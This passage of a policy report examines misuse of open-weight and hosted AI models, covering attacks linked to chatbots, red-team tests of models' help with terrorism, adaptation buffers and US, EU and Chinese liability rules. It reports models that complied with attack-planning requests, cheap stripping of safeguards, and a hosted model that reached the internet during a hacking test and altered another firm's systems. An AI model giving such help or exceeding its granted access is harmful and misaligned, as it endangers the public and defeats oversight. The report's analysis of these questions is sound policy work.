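Police and courts have linked several real attacks to AI products. The table draws on The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) for the attacks in the United States and Israel, and on SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* for the one in Finland.

| Date and place | Attack | AI product | What it contributed |
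|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025, New Orleans | A man killed 14 people and wounded dozens | Meta smart glasses with AI features | He used them to prepare and carry out the attack, but they are also a camera |
| 1 January 2025, Las Vegas | A man activated a bomb in a Tesla Cybertruck and shot himself before it exploded | ChatGPT | He used it in his preparations |
| 5 March 2025, Israel | A teenager tried to stab a policeman at a police station | ChatGPT | He consulted it beforehand |
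| May 2025, Finland | A 16-year-old injured three classmates in a stabbing | ChatGPT | He researched the attack with it for nearly four months |

Breaking Defense (2026) also cites a school shooting in Canada in February 2026. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British nonprofit that counters terrorist activity online, has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted a plot or an attack.

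The Finnish court records show that the boy used ChatGPT for months, but they can't show what he would have done without it. People can plan a stabbing without a chatbot, though months of answers might improve the plan or make a hesitant person more determined.

Organised groups use AI as well. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said it began using AI years ago. The group has since made AI part of its fighting and daily operations. Such interviews reveal uses that never reach a court, although former members may exaggerate or misremember.

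Terrorism researchers mostly expect AI to make familiar attacks easier rather than create new kinds. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and points out that AI strengthens counterterrorism too. Broekaret and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases worse but the likely ones only moderately worse. They note that tools which simplify planning are especially useful to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, because both movements are decentralised and rely partly on people who act alone.

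The most detailed records of models being used for hacking come from the companies that host them, as in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*. The best-documented misuse of open-weight models is generating child sexual abuse images, where the model's contribution is obvious because it produces the illegal image itself.

### Why records miss downloaded models

Three of the four attackers in the table used ChatGPT, a hosted service. ChatGPT has so many users that some attackers will be among them, and OpenAI holds account records that investigators can request, so this doesn't show that open-weight models are safer.

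When someone misuses a downloaded model, nobody but that person may ever know. To learn of it, the police have to seize the right computer and find a conversation that the user may have deleted or never saved. It is seldom possible to tell from a fraudulent email or malicious code which model wrote it. Prosecutors have little reason to mention an AI model if the other evidence is enough for a conviction.

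The effect on the statistics could be large. Suppose that criminals commit 1,000 offences with hosted models and another 1,000 with downloaded ones, and that investigators identify the model in 10% of the hosted cases and 1% of the others. The records would show 100 hosted cases and 10 involving downloads, although the true numbers were equal. (These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real rates.)

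Records of misuse of hosted models have gaps too. Providers choose which cases to publish, and some of those are attempts that their safeguards stopped. Arrests and trials also come months or years after the crime, so the cases known in late 2026 provide little evidence about models released that summer.

### Tests of help with terrorism

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by asking models for help and grading the answers. In a July 2026 pilot study, Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. DW reported that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information.

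The models' compliance depended heavily on what users said about themselves. They complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was openly harmful, and with 42% of the same requests when the stated purpose was research. Each test was a single question with no jailbreak or second attempt, so a persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But the pilot also tested two models whose refusal training other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

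CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a larger round in October. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This strict standard is reasonable for such a dangerous subject, but it means the failures include models that refused nearly everything.

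Safeguards on hosted products from the largest companies have also failed in testing. *Artificial Intelligence* (US Government Accountability Office, November 2026) describes a covert test in which common platforms produced viable attack plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) identifies the platforms as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. The plans were judged viable without anyone trying to carry them out.

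These studies measure how much help a model offers an attacker but not how much it would help the police, so they can't show which side gains more. They do weaken the assumption that hosting a model keeps ordinary terrorists from using it. Breaking Defense argues that AI companies should take attacks with conventional weapons about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire specialists in terrorism.

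Despite its results, Tech Against Terrorism wants action at the points where companies distribute and evaluate open models, rather than a ban. A platform that offers altered models for download, or a company that runs them for paying customers, can check what it is supplying and to whom. Such checks would make models stripped of safeguards harder for a casual user to find, but would not stop someone who already has a copy.

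The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper and Juelich wrote with two colleagues in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a future AI-enabled attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI may occur.

Writing the predictions down now is useful because, after an attack, every side will be tempted to say the attack proves them right. If the predictions came true, that would support the paper's account of which mistakes matter. It would be much weaker evidence about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because a single attack shows only one route that worked, and attacks that defenders prevented with the help of open models might leave no public trace. A prediction also can't settle a disagreement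 unless the two sides expected different results.

### A head start for defenders

Some people favor giving defenders access to a new ability before the public gets it. Helen Toner developed this idea in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepted that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, but argued against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

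Toner's argument depends on the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching last year's best model gets cheaper. A government can monitor the most advanced models by concentrating on a few companies with enormous computing centres. To stop anyone from having a model that can help a novice attack the power grid, it has to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

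*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued that falling training costs make restrictions harder to sustain, so society also has to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equally strong bottleneck, since anyone can copy a file of weights.

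"Adaptation buffer" is Toner's term for the time between an ability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. Defenders know roughly what is coming and can use this time to prepare. In cybersecurity, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new abilities into common security products and plan for recovery after a large attack. In biology, governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and invest in treatments that work against many pathogens. Many of these measures don't need AI. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers them as sketches.

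She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of a particular ability, and researchers can do so by predicting it earlier, for example through uplift trials. She thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025. If so, governments had more than a year to prepare before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026. But Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, finds that governments have not kept up with the spread of open AI to malicious groups.

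The plan is more realistic than a permanent ban, and it gives both sides something they want because defenders get time and the public eventually gets the model. Its success depends on how long the delay before public release lasts.

### How long the head start lasts

Toner described the usual lag between private models and openly available equivalents as "months or years". By late 2026 the lag was mostly months, and it was only about five months between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

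Whether that is enough can be put as a simple calculation:

time exposed = time to build the defence + time to install it − length of the head start

Suppose researchers predict an ability three months before the first hosted model has it, and an open-weight model has it five months after the hosted one. Defenders then have eight months to prepare before the open-weight model has it. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

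| Defence | Build | Install | Time exposed after the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a browser that updates itself | 1 month | 1 month | None, with 6 months to spare |
| Fix for old hospital equipment | 1 month | 12 months | 5 months |
| New vaccine | 11 months | 12 months | 15 months |

A head start of a few months is therefore useful for software that updates itself but far too short for developing a new vaccine. In biology, defenders would have to start long before a dangerous model exists, which favours measures that work against many threats, such as masks and disease monitoring. In this example, an extra six months of delay would eliminate the hospital's exposure but would only shorten the exposure in the vaccine case from 15 months to nine.

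Defenders can also keep using the newest hosted model against attackers who have last year's open one. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases. The defender needs access to the newer model, and the people and software to act on its findings.

No single developer controls the length of the buffer, because it ends when anyone publishes an equally capable model. Amodei thinks restrictions on chip sales and on industrial-scale distillation would slow Chinese developers, which might lengthen the buffer. Both measures would also protect Anthropic from competition.

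Toner acknowledges that her approach may not work. If AI advances very fast, several dangers could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also accepts that critical infrastructure may be extremely hard to secure in time.

### Hospitals and small firms

The organisations that repair their systems most slowly get the least from a head start. A small firm benefits without doing anything if its browser, email and accounting software run as online services that the supplier fixes. A hospital whose scanner runs old software may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve a fix, then find a time to install it when no patient needs the machine.

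A head start can even leave such a hospital worse off for a while. If large companies use the time to find flaws and publish hundreds of repairs, attackers can study the repairs to locate the existing flaws, then attack everyone who has not installed the repairs.

Publishing a capable model doesn't solve this problem for the hospital either, because few small organisations have someone who can run the model, judge its findings and repair the system without breaking it. Small organisations could still benefit if security companies used cheap open-weight models to protect many of them, although attackers would pay the same low prices.

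For these organisations, money and staff during the head start probably matter more than which model they may use. A government could pay specialists to install urgent fixes in hospitals, require manufacturers to support old equipment, and help hospitals disconnect machines that nobody can repair. Developers and governments could also measure progress by how many systems remain unpatched rather than how many flaws defenders have found. If most hospitals were still exposed when an open-weight release was due, the developer would have a reason to wait, unless an equally capable model was already public.

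## Who answers for misuse under current rules

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking. A small company fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing requests and uploads it to a public hosting site. A criminal downloads the copy, runs it on machines rented from a cloud provider, and uses it to break into a hospital in Ohio. The criminal locks the hospital's records and demands a ransom. Surgeons have to postpone operations, and one patient suffers a permanent injury.

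Each of the five parties could have made this attack harder, but under American law in December 2026, only the criminal has clearly broken a rule.

### Five parties to one attack

The criminal committed several federal crimes, including unauthorised access to a computer and wire fraud. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing the attorney general to prioritise such cases when the offender used AI. But the police may never identify the criminal, who may also live in a country that won't hand over suspects. The patient is unlikely to collect any money from the criminal.

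The company that altered the model could have left the refusals in place or supplied its version only to vetted customers. No general federal law forbids removing a model's safeguards. Prosecutors could charge the company with aiding the crime, but they would have to prove it meant to help. The patient could sue for negligence and argue that an attack like this was foreseeable. The company would reply that it owed no duty to a stranger and that the criminal's own decision caused the injury. Whether courts accept that defence depends partly on how predictable the crime was, and they have hardly begun to apply it to model weights.

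The hosting site could have refused or removed a model advertised as having no safeguards, but no general federal law requires a site to enforce its own rules. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, though whether that protection covers a file of model weights is unsettled.

The cloud provider could have checked who its customer was and acted on complaints about attacks from its machines. It normally doesn't look at what its customers run, and many customers choose it partly for that privacy. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court found that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering terrorists the same service as everyone else. The provider would rely on that ruling, although ignoring specific warnings about this customer would weaken its defense.

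The developer had the best chance to prevent the harm. Before publication, it could have fine-tuned a copy, tested how well that copy could hack, and kept the weights private. The hospital can't sue the developer under the federal computer crime statute, which lets victims sue a hacker but rules out claims for negligently designed software. A product liability claim might work better. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but that case concerned a hosted product and the company's own user. Here the victim has no relationship with the developer, and somebody else had altered the model. The developer's licence may disclaim all responsibility, but the patient never agreed to it.

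### The executive order and the voluntary review

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the main federal policy on testing frontier models before release. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and the government helps choose those partners.

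Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no licensing requirement for publishing a model. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify for review. The order also creates no right that a private person can enforce in court, so the hospital couldn't sue a developer for skipping the review.

Companies may still find it hard to refuse the review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether the government would use it to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Ten days later, the order against Fable 5 showed that officials were willing to act against a model after its release.

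On 4 August, officials told leading companies which models they expected to review. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would have to submit them, and that American open-weight models were exempt. The Chinese news site Guancha, citing a Bloomberg report, said Chinese open-weight models were also exempt (*硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试*, 2026).

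The exemption was probably still in place in early December, since no change had become public, but nobody outside the process can be certain because the government was keeping the framework secret. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to release it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who said that open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities increased sharply.

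Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no reason why publishing a model's weights should exempt it from tests that a hosted version would face. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta might have avoided the review anyway, since Ramkumar's sources doubted that its models were strong enough to qualify.

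One argument for the exemption is that open models trail hosted ones, so a government that tests the best hosted models learns about a new ability some months before an open model has it. That helps defenders prepare, but the tests don't show whether a particular open model has the ability or how easily people can strip its safeguards. The exemption also exempts the models that most need testing before release.

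A separate agreement covers companies rather than individual models. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the White House added deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January.

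Meta and Nvidia publish open-weight models, so the agreement covers some open-weight developers. But it is voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. It also doesn't cover any of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In June, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act proposed federal rules and a three-year block on state laws about AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper thought the block could displace three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

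Part of that draft became the first FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would have required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, noted that it would override new state laws on the same subjects. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

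By 4 December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model |
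| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte had not formally backed it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, Maloy. It would allow emergency orders almost at once, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

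A power to block a release would matter more for open weights than any later penalty. The bills offer less to the patient in Ohio. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which fits a case like Muse Spark's, but in the hospital attack the model did what its user wanted. A court might still hold that the developer did not intend the attack, though the clause seems aimed at models that act against people's wishes.

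### California and New York

Two states have laws on frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before deploying it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

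Neither law exempts open weights. California's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so Meta can't avoid the law's duties by offering the model as a download. But the law is about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The injured patient and the locked hospital fall far below that threshold. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches, and the money doesn't go to victims.

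Both laws also exclude most of those involved. The company that removed the safeguards is too small to be covered, and the hosting site and cloud provider are exempt because they didn't train the model. The main duties also wouldn't apply to a foreign developer with modest revenue, however capable its model.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Such a framework could help the patient's lawyers, because a company that published a promise to test altered copies and then skipped the test would find it harder to persuade a jury that it had been careful.

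### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It treats dependence on Chinese suppliers and misuse of their models as parts of one threat, but a measure against one may do nothing about the other.

Dependence on Chinese models gets the most attention, and even the official announcement is titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, despite a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say models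 are harder to remove than equipment because people rename them and build them into other products. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

The comparison is only partly fair, because Huawei's equipment needed parts and updates from Huawei, while users of a downloaded model depend on its developer only for the next version. The committees also worry that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, which would be a risk to the company using it even if no user meant any harm.

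The committees report that someone can strip the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. This is one of the clearest public cases of an open-weight model contributing to a serious intrusion, though the attacker may not have needed that model, since other open and hosted models could do similar work.

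The recommendations mostly address dependence on China. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open models instead. If Airbnb replaced Qwen with one of those, it would depend less on China, but a criminal could still download Qwen, as well as the new American model. Unless its developer tested and limited it, a strong American model would therefore increase the risk of misuse while reducing dependence on China.

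Some of the committees' proposals address misuse, including sharing information about threats and strengthening defences. These would help the Ohio hospital whichever country's model the attacker used.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models but relaxes some of them for open-source models. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence need not prepare the technical documents that other developers must keep for regulators and supply to customers. If it is based outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there. Like other developers, it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

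The licence has to be free, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that ban commercial use or make large users negotiate separate terms. Some of the newer Chinese licences would not qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is:

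operations ≈ 6 × weights in use × training tokens

Training a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold of 10²⁵. Its developer would have to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The Act excuses ordinary open-source developers from some paperwork because publishing a model makes it easier to examine. Publishing a model doesn't reduce the danger from its abilities, however. The Act's preamble also recognises that developers may find it harder to comply after releasing a model as open source.

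These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4 and the first R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though for an open-weight model this would mostly remove the official copy.

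If the same attack hit a hospital in Lyon, the AI Act would probably not apply to the company that altered the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model above, a third is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/600,000 of that threshold. The rule is sensible for people who adapt a model to legal drafting, but it also exempts those who make a model dangerous.

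The hosting site has clearer duties in Europe. The Digital Services Act requires the site to let people report illegal content, and the site can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and leaves it up. It is doubtful whether a model without safeguards is illegal in itself.

A new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply by 9 December 2026, will also make it easier for victims to get compensation. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim without proving negligence. It covers products that go on the market after that date. The patient could use it, but the hospital couldn't, because only individuals may claim. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university would probably be exempt. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model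 to attract customers to its paid service.

### China

China's government supports open release, with conditions. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this line alone. Xi's next point was about security and control, and China's regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis.

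Open release has served China well so far. Webster says it puts Chinese technology into companies around the world, helps startups attract money and staff, and may bring business to Chinese cloud services. It also suits developers who lack the chips to serve every customer. The government could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently didn't consider any of them an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to block such releases, because China already monitors its internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

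On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 14 of them would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

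The draft controls the transfer of technology more than its use. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through a programming interface. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Kimi K3 would therefore stay available. A future model that contained restricted technology might need a licence before its developer could publish it, which would give officials a chance to stop the release.

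The public could comment until 15 November, and the list was still a draft in early December. Exporters must already register in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) stressed that an export control usually isn't a ban. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country, though it came during a trade dispute with the United States.

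The strictest US AI measure of 2026 applied to two hosted models, and the US review of new models excludes those with open weights. China's draft rules would not restrict access to hosted models but could require a licence for new open releases. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the Chinese draft is better targeted, although officials may use it mainly to protect Chinese technology.

### What can still work after publication

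MacCarthy thinks governments give up too easily on controlling published models. He would ban models that fail a safety assessment, and argues that people mostly get open models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on clouds owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these. The journalist Tony Peng has objected that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". MacCarthy replies that governments also outlaw guns and child sexual abuse images knowing that some criminals will get them.

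Such a ban would hinder casual offenders, but MacCarthy understates how easily determined ones could still get a copy. A hosting duty should therefore concentrate on copies altered to remove safeguards, where the burden on honest users is lower. Even this would inconvenience researchers who study safeguards, and a site can't recognise every altered copy from its label.

Duties on cloud providers are more promising for very large models. Webster notes that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware, so few criminals could do it at home. Without monitoring everything its customers do, a provider could verify those who rent that much computing power and suspend those whose machines attack others. These duties can't prevent misuse of smaller models that run on a personal computer, or of models run on clouds in countries that don't cooperate.

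Licence terms are effective against identifiable companies with something to lose. A developer can sue a business that breaks its licence, and Chinese developers evidently expect large customers to negotiate when a licence requires it. The threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract won't deter someone about to commit a serious crime. Enforcement also depends on the developer's willingness to sue, and victims usually can't enforce a contract they didn't sign.

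Liability could give developers a reason to be careful before release, but only if victims can trace the harm to them. Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 5%. The test would save society $5 million on average, so the developer should run it. But if victims could identify the model and win in only one case out of 20, the test would save the developer $250,000 in expected damages, which is less than it costs. The difficulty of tracing downloaded models therefore weakens liability where it is most needed. A fine for skipping the test avoids this problem, because a regulator doesn't have to connect the developer with a particular crime.

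Victims also can't recover much from a bankrupt startup, an anonymous uploader or a foreign company with no assets in the victim's country. Even a rich developer might be unable to pay for the largest harms. Compulsory insurance would help victims recover from the first group, but insurers would struggle to price a rare catastrophe.

Export controls can't recall a published model either. American export rules generally don't cover software already published without restrictions. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, since a developer needs them to train the next model. Z.AI is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, but the listing doesn't stop an American from downloading GLM-5.3. Export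 controls also don't cover domestic misuse, such as a criminal in Ohio using an American model against an American hospital.

Because all these tools are less effective across borders, MacCarthy wants the United States and China to cooperate on specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to pass a safety review first. This would give China a reason to agree on common tests. He argues that the American government has removed that incentive by exempting open models from its review.
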